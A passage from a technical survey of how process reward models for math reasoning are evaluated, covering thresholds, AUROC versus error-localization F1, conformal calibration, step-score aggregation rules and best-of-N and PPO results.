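Suppose the scores of sound and wrong steps follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUROC of 0.825. A threshold that flags 10% of sound steps would then catch about 52% of wrong ones. With the same PRM and threshold, 56% of flags are correct if 20% of steps are wrong, but only 21% are correct if 5% of steps are wrong. The lower figure is close to what Gull and colleagues found in solutions with right answers, where one in four flags was correct.

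Gull and colleagues also checked whether 0.5 was a bad choice by picking a threshold on one half of the solutions and testing it on the other. The F1 for steps fell by 0.006, so tuning didn't help. Among solutions with correct answers, no threshold reached a precision of 0.80 on the test half.

The bell-curve example suggests why. When 5% of steps are wrong, the PRM must flag wrong steps at 76 times the rate it flags sound ones to reach a precision of 0.80. Only an extremely low threshold would achieve that, and it would catch about 1% of the wrong steps.

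The task was harder because 175 of the 178 wrong steps in right-answer solutions were calculation slips, which can be tiny. One example in the paper gives $0.92979^{2/3}$ as 0.95300, when the correct value is 0.95263. A PRM is unlikely to detect such an error from the text without doing the calculation.

A program that recalculates each displayed result is better suited to these errors. Experts reviewed 189 of its flags on solutions by other language models and confirmed 171 as real slips. But the program can't detect a wrong principle. Even together, the program and a language-model judge found only 36% of the flawed steps that experts had marked in solutions with correct answers.

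The study covers one field, and its 60 problems include more symbolic and multi-part answers than the full benchmark. The share of false flags may differ in other subjects, but the effect of rare errors will still apply.

### Measures that need no threshold

Step AUROC compares PRMs without a threshold and is less sensitive than precision to the share of wrong steps. However, it is a weak guide to how well a PRM will locate first errors, because it averages over all pairs of sound and wrong steps, while one false alarm is enough to make the PRM fail on a solution.

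The same bell curves show how far apart the two measures can be. If the AUROC is 0.825, steps are independent and the error comes after three sound steps, the best localization F1 on nine-step solutions is about 43, with a threshold that flags about 6% of sound steps. On 25-step solutions with an error after ten sound steps, the best F1 is about 29, with a threshold that flags only about 2.5% of sound steps. Keeping the threshold from the shorter solutions would lower that F1 to about 22.

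Average precision, which is precision averaged over thresholds as recall rises, is more informative than AUROC when errors are rare. Unlike AUROC, it falls if many of the steps the PRM scores lowest are sound. It also depends on the share of wrong steps, so it allows fair comparisons only between PRMs tested on the same solutions.

For first-error localization, an evaluator can try every threshold and plot error accuracy against correct accuracy. If one PRM's curve lies above another's throughout, that PRM is better whatever threshold the user picks. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how many false alarms the user will accept. The evaluator can also compare PRMs at the same false-alarm rate by taking a single number from each curve, such as the error accuracy when correct accuracy is 90%.

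Such curves for the PRMs that Pisano and Navigli compared would show whether regression separated sound steps from wrong ones better than classification did, or only raised one of the two accuracies while lowering the other.

### Adjusting scores for uncertainty

A PRM can give two steps the same score even when the amount of evidence for each score is very different. Part of the uncertainty comes from the training labels. If 60% of all possible continuations from a step would succeed, a sample of 16 will show fewer than half succeeding about 14% of the time.

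*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a PRM called BetaPRM to output two numbers for each step. The first, $\mu$, is the estimated chance that the solution will succeed from that step. The second, $\kappa$, is higher when the estimate is more reliable. Together they describe a beta distribution, a probability curve over values from 0 to 1. BetaPRM learns to assign a high probability to the number of successes observed among the 16 continuations.

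The standard deviation of the estimate, and a score that subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of it, are

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}, \qquad r = \mu - \lambda\sigma$$

For example, take two steps with $\mu = 0.6$ and set $\lambda = 1$. If $\kappa$ is 47 for the first step and 3 for the second, their adjusted scores are 0.53 and 0.36. A threshold of 0.5 then flags only the second step, although it would have flagged neither before the adjustment.

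The adjustment can only lower scores, so at a fixed threshold it flags at least as many steps as before. A developer who adopts it should choose the threshold again. Otherwise, any gain in error accuracy might come from flagging more steps.

There is little evidence so far that this approach improves error detection. Li and colleagues compare BetaPRM with a standard PRM on VisualProcessBench, using F1 over individual steps and four different base models:

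| Base model | Standard PRM | BetaPRM |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | 61.90 | 61.90 |
| InternVL3-8B | 60.69 | 61.85 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 61.54 | 60.97 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.23 | 62.91 |

The average gain is about 0.3 points. Li and colleagues describe $\mu$ as BetaPRM's ordinary step score, so the table mainly tests the new training method. It doesn't isolate the effect of subtracting uncertainty before applying a threshold.

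One system restarts a solution at the earliest step whose adjusted score falls below a cutoff, keeping everything before that step and sampling new continuations from there. If no step falls below the cutoff, it restarts from the most uncertain one. On MathVision, a set of math problems with images, this system reached 26.0% accuracy with one base model. A version with a standard PRM and a simpler uncertainty estimate, $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, reached 22.4% and generated more text. The two versions also differed in when they stopped sampling and which answer they selected, so the restart rule may account for only part of the gain.

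### Limiting the false-alarm rate

Choosing the threshold with the best F1 puts no limit on false alarms. If a user needs one, a standard statistical method called conformal prediction can provide it. For a PRM, the method works as follows:

1. Collect $m$ clean solutions from the same source as the solutions the PRM will judge later.
2. Record the lowest step score in each.
3. Choose the largest acceptable share of clean solutions with a false alarm, $\alpha$, and round $\alpha(m+1)$ down to a whole number $j$.
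4. Sort the recorded scores from lowest to highest and use the $j$-th as the threshold.

The threshold then falsely flags a new clean solution with probability at most $\alpha$. This happens only if the solution's lowest score is below the $j$-th lowest recorded score, which has probability at most $j/(m+1)$ because all $m+1$ solutions come from the same source. The method uses one number per solution, so it doesn't assume that steps are independent. It also accounts for length automatically, because longer solutions have more chances of a low score.

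With 20 clean solutions, as in LSR-Ben's development sets, and a limit of 10%, $j$ is 2 and the threshold is the second-lowest recorded score. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 clean solutions, because $j$ would be 0 with fewer.

The limit on the false-alarm rate holds on average over possible samples of clean solutions. An unlucky sample of 20 could give an actual rate of 20%, while with 200 the rate would usually stay within about 4 percentage points of the target.

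The limit also fails if later solutions come from a different source. With a threshold set on GSM8K solutions, Skywork-PRM-7B flagged 68% of error-free solutions to Olympiad problems.

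## Computing a whole-solution ranking score

Ranking whole solutions needs no threshold, because the test only compares scores with each other. An evaluator computes a ranking score in three steps:

1. Label each solution as correct or incorrect.
2. Combine each solution's step scores into one score. An ORM already gives one.
3. Compare the scores of correct solutions with those of incorrect ones.

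Evaluators can label a solution correct based on its final answer or on whether its steps are free of errors. Most use the final answer. A reward model then loses credit for giving a low score to a solution that reaches the right answer through flawed steps.

### Combining step scores

The four common aggregation rules are based on different assumptions about what a step score means. *VersaPRM* (2025), which trains a PRM for several subjects, considers the last three.

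| Rule | Solution score | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Product | $\prod_t r_t$ | Each score is the chance that the step is right, given that the earlier steps are |
| Minimum | $\min_t r_t$ | A solution is only as good as its worst step |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t r_t$ | All steps count equally, and good steps can make up for a bad one |
| Last step | $r_n$ | The last score already takes the whole solution into account |

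A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels estimates the chance of success from each step, so its scores for a correct solution to a hard problem might rise from 0.4 to 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 as less work remains. The product of these scores is 0.16 and the minimum is 0.4, even though the last score implies that the finished solution is certainly correct. Zhang and colleagues, of the Qwen team, therefore argue for using the last step's score with such PRMs. They add that multiplying the estimates makes no sense because they depend on each other. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) had already found that the last step's score worked poorly for PRMs trained on human step labels and much better for those trained on Monte Carlo labels.

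*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* uses the last step for another reason, which is that a later step can repair an earlier error. Its PRM estimates the chance $\alpha_t$ that step $t$ breaks a sound solution and the chance $\beta_t$ that it repairs a broken one. The chance that the solution is sound after step $t$ is then

$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\beta_t, \qquad p_0 = 1$$

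If errors are never repaired, every $\beta_t$ is 0 and the last score becomes $\prod_t(1-\alpha_t)$, which is the product rule. Removing repair from the model lowered its average best-of-N accuracy on these solutions slightly, from 74.4% to 73.6%.

Solution length affects the rules differently. In the next table, a PRM gives every correct step 0.95 and a wrong step in the middle of the solution 0.5. The geometric mean is the $n$-th root of the product.

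| | Product | Minimum | Mean | Last step | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps, clean | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 20 steps, clean | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 4 steps, one wrong | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 20 steps, one wrong | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The product ranks the short flawed solution above the long clean one. This would be reasonable if each sound step really had a 5% chance of being wrong, but many PRMs routinely score sound steps slightly below 1, so the product penalizes solutions for being long. *StrictPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark that keeps step scores fixed and varies the aggregation rule, notes that this bias was already well known from other work on scoring sequences.

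The minimum looks unaffected by length here only because all sound steps have the same score. If 2% of sound steps independently scored below 0.5, the minimum would fall below 0.5 in 8% of four-step clean solutions and 33% of 20-step ones. The mean is instead too lenient on long solutions, since one wrong step barely lowers their score. The geometric mean removes the product's length penalty but also reduces the effect of each error in long solutions.

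The choice of rule sometimes matters little. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared rules over 54 combinations of base model, training objective, generator and problem set. Average best-of-N accuracy was 47.45% with the mean, 47.34% with the minimum and 47.01% with the product. Even the maximum, which uses only the highest step score, reached 45.88%. The solutions averaged only about three steps, so length could have little effect, and the PRMs were trained on Monte Carlo labels, so any single score carried some information about the final answer. I would expect larger differences with 20-step solutions.

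*Grounding the Score* (2026) compared five rules for PRMs that read images and text, and found the geometric mean best or nearly best for best-of-8. Another rule turns a first-error prediction into a ranking score by dividing the error's position by the number of steps. Its results were generally close to the geometric mean's.

### The measures on one set of numbers

Once each solution has a single score, an evaluator can compare the scores in several ways. The table shows invented scores from two reward models on an easy and a hard problem, with four solutions per problem.

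| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, correct solutions | 0.92, 0.88, 0.85 | 0.75, 0.60, 0.55 |
| Easy problem, incorrect solution | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Hard problem, correct solution | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Hard problem, incorrect solutions | 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.70, 0.65, 0.62 |

Pairwise accuracy is how often a reward model scores a correct solution higher than an incorrect solution to the same problem. Model A ranks one of three pairs correctly on the easy problem and two of three on the hard one.

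One-against-many accuracy measures how often a correct solution outscores all $m$ incorrect ones, so guessing succeeds with probability $1/(m+1)$. On the hard problem, $m$ is 3 and that probability is 25%. Model A fails there because the correct solution outscores two of the incorrect ones but not the third, which scores 0.40.

Pooled AUROC compares every correct solution with every incorrect one, including solutions to different problems. Within-problem AUROC compares only solutions to the same problem and then averages over problems. Best-of-4 checks the top-scoring solution to each problem.

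| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 50% | 100% |
| One-against-three, hard problem | fails | succeeds |
| Pooled AUROC | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Within-problem AUROC | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Best-of-4 accuracy | 50% | 100% |

Model B orders the solutions to both problems perfectly, yet Model A has the higher pooled AUROC.

Pairwise accuracy and within-problem AUROC agree here but can differ when problems have unequal numbers of pairs. With 16 solutions per problem, a problem with eight correct solutions has 64 pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution, while a problem with one correct solution has 15. Pairwise accuracy over all pairs therefore gives more weight to problems of medium difficulty, while within-problem AUROC weights problems equally. Neither metric can include a problem whose solutions are all correct or all incorrect, because it has no such pairs.

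Ties also need a rule, especially when a language model acts as the judge. Malik and colleagues had such judges rate each of four solutions from 1 to 10, and the judges often gave several the same rating. A correct solution that tied for first earned a half, a third or a quarter of a point, depending on how many solutions tied. A judge that gives every solution the same rating therefore scores 25%, the same as guessing.

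### How pooling rewards recognising easy problems

Model A's high pooled AUROC comes from comparisons between problems. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) separates the two kinds of pair:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{N_{\text{same}}A_{\text{same}} + N_{\text{diff}}A_{\text{diff}}}{N_{\text{same}} + N_{\text{diff}}}$$

$N$ is the number of correct–incorrect pairs from the same problem or from different problems, and $A$ is the share of those pairs in which the correct solution scores higher. Model A has 6 same-problem pairs with $A_{\text{same}} = 0.5$ and 10 different-problem pairs with $A_{\text{diff}} = 0.9$, so its pooled AUROC is 0.75. Most of the correct solutions belong to the easy problem and most of the incorrect ones to the hard problem, so a model can win most comparisons by giving high scores to every solution to the easy problem. A program that gave 0.75 to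 all four solutions to the easy problem and 0.25 to all four solutions to the hard one, without reading any of them, would also have a pooled AUROC of 0.75.

As the number of problems grows, a smaller share of pairs comes from the same problem. With 500 problems and the same number of solutions to each, that share is at most 0.2%. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* studies how well a language model's certainty predicts whether its answer is right. On average, 99.05% of its pairs combined answers to different questions. One measure of certainty had a pooled AUROC of 0.799, but the share of same-question pairs it ordered correctly was only 0.583.

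Task difficulty alone can produce very high pooled scores. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) tested a predictor that used each task's difficulty but no information from the agent's run. Its pooled AUROC was 0.9454, but its within-task AUROC was exactly 0.5 because all runs of a task got the same score. A predictor that used the first five turns of a run reached only 0.5428 within tasks.

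*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out that estimating a problem's difficulty from the other attempts at it ranks incorrect solutions above correct ones. On the easy problem above, each correct solution has two correct solutions among the other three, while the incorrect one has three. The incorrect solution therefore ranks first, and the within-problem AUROC is 0 instead of 0.5.

A test with only one solution per problem has no same-problem pairs. *STEP* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) scores one chain of reasoning per question and reports an AUROC of 75.9 out of 100 with Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. That figure alone can't show how much the scores depend on the reasoning and how much on the difficulty of the question.

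Pooling also gives much of the weight to the solutions that verifiers judge most accurately. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 language models as verifiers and found that they accepted correct solutions less often on harder problems, while difficulty had no consistent effect on how often they rejected incorrect ones. Easy problems supply most of the correct solutions in a pooled test, so the pooled score understates the verifiers' weakness on hard problems.

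Pooled AUROC is the better measure for deciding when a system should decline to answer, because the system has to compare solutions to different problems. The evaluator needs a within-problem measure when the task is to choose among several solutions to one problem. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) averages AUROC over its four subsets because pooling them can reverse the order of two methods. This only partly corrects the problem, since problems within a subset still differ in difficulty.

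### Why best-of-N depends only on the top candidate

Best-of-N depends only on the highest-scoring solution. Suppose a problem has 16 solutions, eight of them correct. If one incorrect solution scores highest and the other seven incorrect ones score lowest, the AUROC for that problem is 0.875, but best-of-16 returns a wrong answer. If one correct solution scores highest and the other seven correct ones score lowest, the AUROC is only 0.125, but best-of-16 returns a correct answer.

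The raw accuracy also depends on how many of the solutions are correct. An evaluator can allow for this by calculating how much of the possible improvement the reward model achieves:

$$\eta = \frac{\text{best-of-}N\text{ accuracy} - \text{accuracy of a random choice}}{\text{share of problems with a correct solution} - \text{accuracy of a random choice}}$$

A value of 0 means selection is no better than random, and 1 means it is perfect. In the example above, Model A has an $\eta$ of 0 and Model B an $\eta$ of 1.

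Majority vote is a harder baseline to beat, and it needs no reward model. In the best-of-8 test in *AceMath*, majority vote averaged 64.95% over seven problem sets, and perfect selection would have reached 77.21%. The best reward model reached 69.53%, which closed about 37% of the gap between majority vote and perfect selection. Four general reward models near the top of RewardBench scored between 61.3% and 62.8%, worse than majority vote.

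Results at one value of $N$ may not hold at another. More samples give the reward model more correct solutions to choose from, but also more chances to overrate an incorrect one, a risk that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes. With one of the 1-billion-parameter baseline PRMs that Zhang, Gao and colleagues trained, accuracy on GSM-Plus fell from 43.6% at $N = 8$ to 29.5% at $N = 128$. With the best reward model in *AceMath*, accuracy on that paper's own test rose from 72.6% to 74.4% over the same range. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* both report an average over several values of $N$, which does not show whether accuracy rises or falls as $N$ grows.

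### What a high score can hide

A program that only compares final answers with the reference reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.888 on the physics solutions of Yeadon and colleagues, without locating any errors. If it scores a matching answer 1 and any other answer 0, its pooled AUROC for separating clean solutions from flawed ones is also 0.888. If solutions were instead labeled by whether their final answer matches the reference, its AUROC would be 1.

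Language models given a reference answer partly behave like this program. In a second experiment, Yeadon and colleagues kept the solutions the same but changed the reference answer. When they presented a flawed solution's own wrong answer as the correct one, seven models flagged such solutions 65.9 percentage points less often than when given the true answer. In 177 cases, a model had located the first error exactly without a reference answer. The models passed the solution in 1.1% of these cases when given the true answer and in 55.4% when given the false one.

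A reward model usually has no reference answer, but one that can solve the problem itself might compare answers in the same way. Checking whether the model still ranks clean solutions above flawed ones that reach the right answer would help to rule this out.

A high score can also come from a feature that happens to accompany correct answers in one set of solutions. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026), a scorer for GSM8K solutions checked only whether the final answer was in the required box. The table shows how well the scorer separated correct from incorrect solutions before and after the language model that wrote them improved.

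| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions with a boxed answer | 42% | 98% |
| Correct solutions | 30.2% | 64.7% |
| AUROC of the scorer | 0.919 | 0.506 |
| Best-of-16 accuracy | 73.4% | 67.3% |
| Share of possible improvement, $\eta$ | 0.76 | 0.09 |

At first, a missing box was a good sign of a wrong answer. After training, nearly every solution had a box, so the scorer was almost useless. Best-of-16 accuracy fell by only 6 points because a randomly chosen solution was now much more likely to be correct, but $\eta$ clearly shows how much worse the scorer became. An AUROC measured on one model's solutions is therefore weak evidence of the AUROC on another model's solutions, even on the same problems.

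### How well ranking scores predict results in use

The largest comparison between ranking accuracy and best-of-N results comes from RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues had each of 113 reward models choose among 16 responses per prompt on seven tests, including GSM8K, MATH and a coding test. The models' average benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average best-of-16 results. Scores on the benchmark's math section predicted the math and coding results especially well.

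This correlation covers models of very different quality, so it is less useful for choosing between two good ones. One reward model with a benchmark score of 68.7 had a best-of-16 result of 52.4, while another with a score of 60.0 reached 53.6. The responses also came from a fairly weak language model. Malik and colleagues tried stronger language models, but these answered correctly so often that the choice of reward model made little difference.

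Ranking accuracy predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 reward models, using an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Before PPO, the language model averaged 54.1 on their tests.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family and similar prompts, higher-scoring | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
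| Same model family and similar prompts, low-scoring | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Different base model | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Same model family, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The benchmark identified the worst reward models. But among the nine in the first row, a 19-point difference in benchmark score had no visible effect on the result of training. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, also had the best best-of-16 result, yet PPO with it raised the language model's average by only 0.4 points. This reward model came from a different base model than the language model being trained. Malik and colleagues found similar results with other ranking benchmarks and recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

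Part of the reason may be that reinforcement learning uses the size of the differences between scores, while ranking accuracy depends only on their order. Training also changes the language model, so the reward model has to score responses unlike those in the benchmark.

Newer studies mostly concern general assistants, but they also find that ranking accuracy predicts training results poorly. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a better chat model. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to produce longer responses that received higher rewards. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, response lengths were much more stable, and accuracy on the AIME 2025 math competition was about 3% higher.

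*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, compares rankings of reward models directly. The rank correlation between its scores and later results was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. Both correlations were higher than those of the two other personalized benchmarks in the comparison. However, the values are consistent with a ranking of only six reward models, which would be too few to support a firm conclusion.

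*R-Align* (2026) examines reward models that write a rationale before choosing a response. Their accuracy on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2 and HelpSteer3, had correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the results of reinforcement learning. A score on HelpSteer3 that also required a sound rationale had a correlation of 0.947. Accuracy on HelpSteer3 ranged only from 73% to 76%, which makes a strong correlation unlikely, and the comparison includes the paper's own models, which were trained using checks on their rationales. Even so, the result suggests that checking a reward model's rationale can reveal differences that ranking accuracy misses.

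## Why the two scores can rank models differently

Two new hypothetical reward models, again called A and B, both score the same four clean and four flawed solutions. The threshold is 0.5, and the aggregation rule is the minimum.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest step score, clean solutions | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.05 |
| Lowest step score, flawed solutions | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 |
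| First flag in flawed solutions | last step, after the error | first wrong step |
| Error accuracy | 0% | 100% |
| Correct accuracy | 100% | 75% |
| Localization F1 | 0 | 86 |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.75 |

In the flawed solutions, Model A gives 0.9 to every step except the last. It orders all 16 pairs of clean and flawed solutions correctly but locates no errors. Model B locates every error, but it misjudges one clean solution and ranks it below all four flawed ones, so it orders 4 of the 16 pairs incorrectly. A developer choosing by AUROC would keep Model A, and one choosing by localization F1 would keep Model B.

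A different threshold wouldn't help Model A, because it gives the wrong steps the same score as sound ones. Its AUROC is still perfect because the minimum doesn't depend on where the lowest score falls. Shuffling the step scores within each solution would leave both models' AUROC unchanged, but Model B would no longer locate the errors reliably. The product and the mean don't depend on step order either.

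### What good localization guarantees

Good localization does guarantee something about ranking if the solution score is the minimum and the labels are clean or flawed. A PRM passes a clean solution only if every step scores at least the threshold $\tau$, so the solution's minimum is at least $\tau$. It locates an error only if it flags a step, so that solution's minimum is below $\tau$. Every clean solution it passes therefore outscores every flawed solution whose error it locates. With $e$ for error accuracy and $c$ for correct accuracy, these pairs make up a share $ec$ of all pairs, so

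$$\text{AUROC} \ge ec$$

If $e$ and $c$ are both 1, the AUROC must be 1, so perfect localization implies perfect ranking. Model A shows that a model can rank perfectly without localizing perfectly. Model B's AUROC is the lowest its accuracies allow, $1 \times 0.75 = 0.75$.

The proof uses only the fact that the PRM flagged the flawed solution somewhere. With $d$ for the share of flawed solutions that it flags at any step, the same reasoning gives a tighter lower bound and also an upper one:

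$$cd \le \text{AUROC} \le 1-(1-c)(1-d)$$

The upper bound holds because every clean solution that the PRM flags scores below every flawed solution that it passes. Error accuracy doesn't appear in the bound, and AUROC can take any value when $e$ is 0.

Medical statisticians have the same problem when they know a diagnostic test's accuracy at only one cutoff. The ROC curve plots the share of true cases detected against the share of false alarms at every cutoff, and the AUROC is the area under it. Van den Hout (2003) derived lower and upper bounds on the area for a curve known at one point in *The Area under an ROC Curve with Limited Information*. Stein proved several theorems about such bounds in *General bounds on the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*. If the curve never bends upwards, it lies on or above the straight lines from the known point to the curve's two ends,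 which raises the lower bound to $(c+d)/2$. This formula gives 0.875 for Model B, and its actual area is smaller, so its curve must bend upwards.

The localization F1 alone also sets a minimum for the AUROC. A harmonic mean is never larger than the geometric mean, so $ec \ge F^2$, with $F$ on a scale from 0 to 1. An F1 of 71 or more therefore guarantees an AUROC above 0.5, the level of guessing.

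The guarantee is often weak for real PRMs. The accuracies that Zhang and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B imply a lower bound on its AUROC of 0.77 on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, but only 0.51 on the Omni-MATH part. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, the bound on Omni-MATH is 0.26. The true values are probably much higher, because a PRM still orders many pairs correctly when it has misjudged one of the solutions.

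With other aggregation rules, even perfect localization does not guarantee correct ranking. Suppose a correct solution has five steps that each score 0.8, and a flawed one has a wrong step at 0.45 and four others at 0.99. At a threshold of 0.5, the PRM finds the wrong step and flags no others. But multiplying the step scores gives 0.33 for the correct solution and 0.43 for the flawed one, so the flawed solution ranks higher.

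### Scores on a different scale

The simplest cause of disagreement is the scale of the scores. Suppose a third model gives 0.6 to every first error and at least 0.8 to every other step. Its AUROC is 1, but with a threshold of 0.5 it flags nothing, so its localization F1 is 0. Squaring every score turns 0.6 into 0.36 and 0.8 into 0.64, which raises the F1 to 100 and leaves the AUROC unchanged.

Applying a strictly increasing function to a model's step scores can change which step first falls below a fixed threshold, and so change the predicted first error. It doesn't change the ranking of whole solutions if the solution score is the minimum or the last step score, because it preserves the order of those scores. It may change the ranking if the solution score is the mean or the product. A developer can undo disagreements caused by this kind of rescaling by tuning the threshold, so an evaluator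 should rule it out before looking for other causes.

Evaluators also choose how much text each score covers. Implicit reward models score a solution by comparing the probabilities that a trained language model and a reference model assign to each token, then summing these comparisons. To judge a step, an evaluator can use either the running total up to that step or the contribution of that step alone.

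For example, suppose three steps contribute 1.0, 1.0 and −1.5. The running total after the third step is 0.5, which the sigmoid function turns into 0.62, so the step passes a threshold of 0.5. If the third step is scored on its own, its −1.5 becomes 0.18, which is below the threshold, so the step is flagged. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) scored ProcessBench both ways and found that scoring steps individually gave a higher localization F1 for every method it compared. This choice would not change a ranking of whole solutions by their totals.

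### Soundness of a step and chance of success

Tuning can't remove the disagreement if the PRM's scores measure something other than whether a step is sound, such as the solution's chance of success. A step's soundness depends only on what the solution already contains, while the chance of success also depends on what the writer does next. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish PRMs, which should judge whether the current step is correct, from value models, which predict whether the solution will reach the right answer.

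In the next table, a hypothetical value model gives the exact chance of success after every step. The first solution has no errors, but the problem is hard and the writer often fails even after a correct start. The second contains an error that the writer often notices and corrects, but didn't this time.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | True first error | First flag at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
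| Clean solution, hard problem | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | none | step 1 |
| Wrong-answer solution, easy problem | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 | step 2 | step 3 |

The model misjudges both solutions on the localization test, so its F1 is 0, but it ranks them correctly by either last-step score or minimum step score. No single threshold gets both solutions right on the localization test, because passing the clean solution requires a threshold of at most 0.3 and locating the error requires one above 0.6.

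Nikulkov notes that the expected final reward depends on both the text so far and the language model that continues it. If a stronger model takes over after a wrong step, the chance of success goes up, but the location of the first error doesn't change.

Monte Carlo labels introduce the same difference into training. If a step is labeled "correct" when at least one of eight continuations succeeds, a wrong step from which the writer recovers one time in five is labeled "correct" with probability $1-0.8^8 \approx 83\%$. A sound step from which only one continuation in 20 succeeds is labeled "wrong" with probability $0.95^8 \approx 66\%$. Even a PRM that predicts these labels perfectly will therefore flag some errors late and flag some sound steps in hard problems.

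One model can also produce both kinds of score. In *DuaShepherd*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained one PRM on human labels of step correctness and another on Monte Carlo labels. They used both PRMs to label the same solutions, then trained a single network on those labels with two outputs, one for correctness and one for the potential to reach the right answer. The correctness output locates errors far better, but the potential output selects more right answers when the solutions come from one of the three models they tested. Their final score is the product of the two outputs, so a step scores high only if both are high.

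### A signal at the final answer

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* describes a preliminary experiment with a real PRM similar to Model A. The PRM estimated the probability that each prefix contained an error, and training used the highest of these estimates to predict whether the final answer was wrong. The highest error probability corresponds to the lowest correctness score, so training directly optimized the minimum rule.

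The PRM's localization F1 on the MATH part of ProcessBench improved at first and then collapsed. On 1,024 wrong-answer solutions, its average error probability stayed near zero until the last step, where it rose sharply. The last prefix contains the whole solution, so the PRM could predict the training label from that prefix alone, without assigning a high error probability to any earlier step.

The method that the paper proposes instead takes a weighted average of the error probabilities $p_t$, with more weight on the higher ones:

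$$P = \sum_t w_t p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/T}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature. When it is near 0, $P$ almost equals the highest probability. Suppose $T = 1$ and a ten-step solution has a wrong answer, with its first error at step 4. A PRM that outputs 1 for the last prefix and 0 for the others gets a $P$ of only 0.23. If it outputs 1 from step 4 onwards, $P$ is 0.86, much closer to the target of 1. The PRM could raise $P$ further by flagging the sound steps too, but similar steps appear in solutions with right answers, where flagging them would increase the training loss.

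The break and repair probabilities in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* show another reason why final answers teach a PRM little about early steps. When the PRM trains on a final answer, the correction to step $t$'s break probability is proportional to how much the solution's state after that step still affects its final state. In this model, that effect is

$$\prod_{j>t}(1-\alpha_j-\beta_j)$$

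where $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are the break and repair probabilities of step $j$. With values of 0.1 and 0.2 at each of five later steps, the product is $0.7^5 \approx 0.17$. Other things being equal, the final answer then corrects this step about one-sixth as strongly as it corrects the last step. This fits the paper's finding that training without step labels hurts localization much more than best-of-N.

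Several published PRMs may also rely heavily on the final answer. Zhang and colleagues examined which step scored lowest in solutions sampled for a best-of-8 test. For four open PRMs, including Skywork-PRM-7B, it was the final step more than 40% of the time. The researchers interpret this as a shift from judging the process to judging the outcome. The evidence is suggestive, but a PRM could also score the final step lowest after correctly flagging an early error, if it gives even lower scores to the steps that depend on that error.

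Labels from a language model can have a similar bias. *ScalePRM* (2025) compares labels from a verifier that saw the reference answer with labels from repeated votes on each step. According to the paper, the verifier tended to accept flawed steps when the final answer was right and reject sound steps when it was wrong. PRMs trained on the step votes had a higher localization F1, 67.5 against 66.4 for one type of PRM and 65.7 against 63.2 for another. These gaps are too small for the bias to explain a large disagreement between the tests.

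### Steps after the first error

Scores after the first flag have no effect on localization, but they can change a solution's rank. In this example, the first two of eight steps score 0.95, and the third is wrong and scores 0.2. The two flawed rows differ only in the scores of the last five steps.

| | Product | Minimum | Mean | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean solution, every step at 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
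| Flawed solution, later steps at 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Flawed solution, later steps at 0.10 | below 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The PRM locates the error whether or not its scores recover afterward. If they do recover, the flawed solution has a higher mean score and a higher last-step score than the clean one, so either measure ranks it first.

PRMs differ in how they score steps after the first error partly because many never train on them. Zhang and colleagues removed every step after the first one labelled wrong from their Monte Carlo training data, reasoning that the validity of later steps no longer mattered. This is sensible when training a model to locate the first error. But the model isn't taught how to score later steps, and a developer who aggregates step scores may include them.
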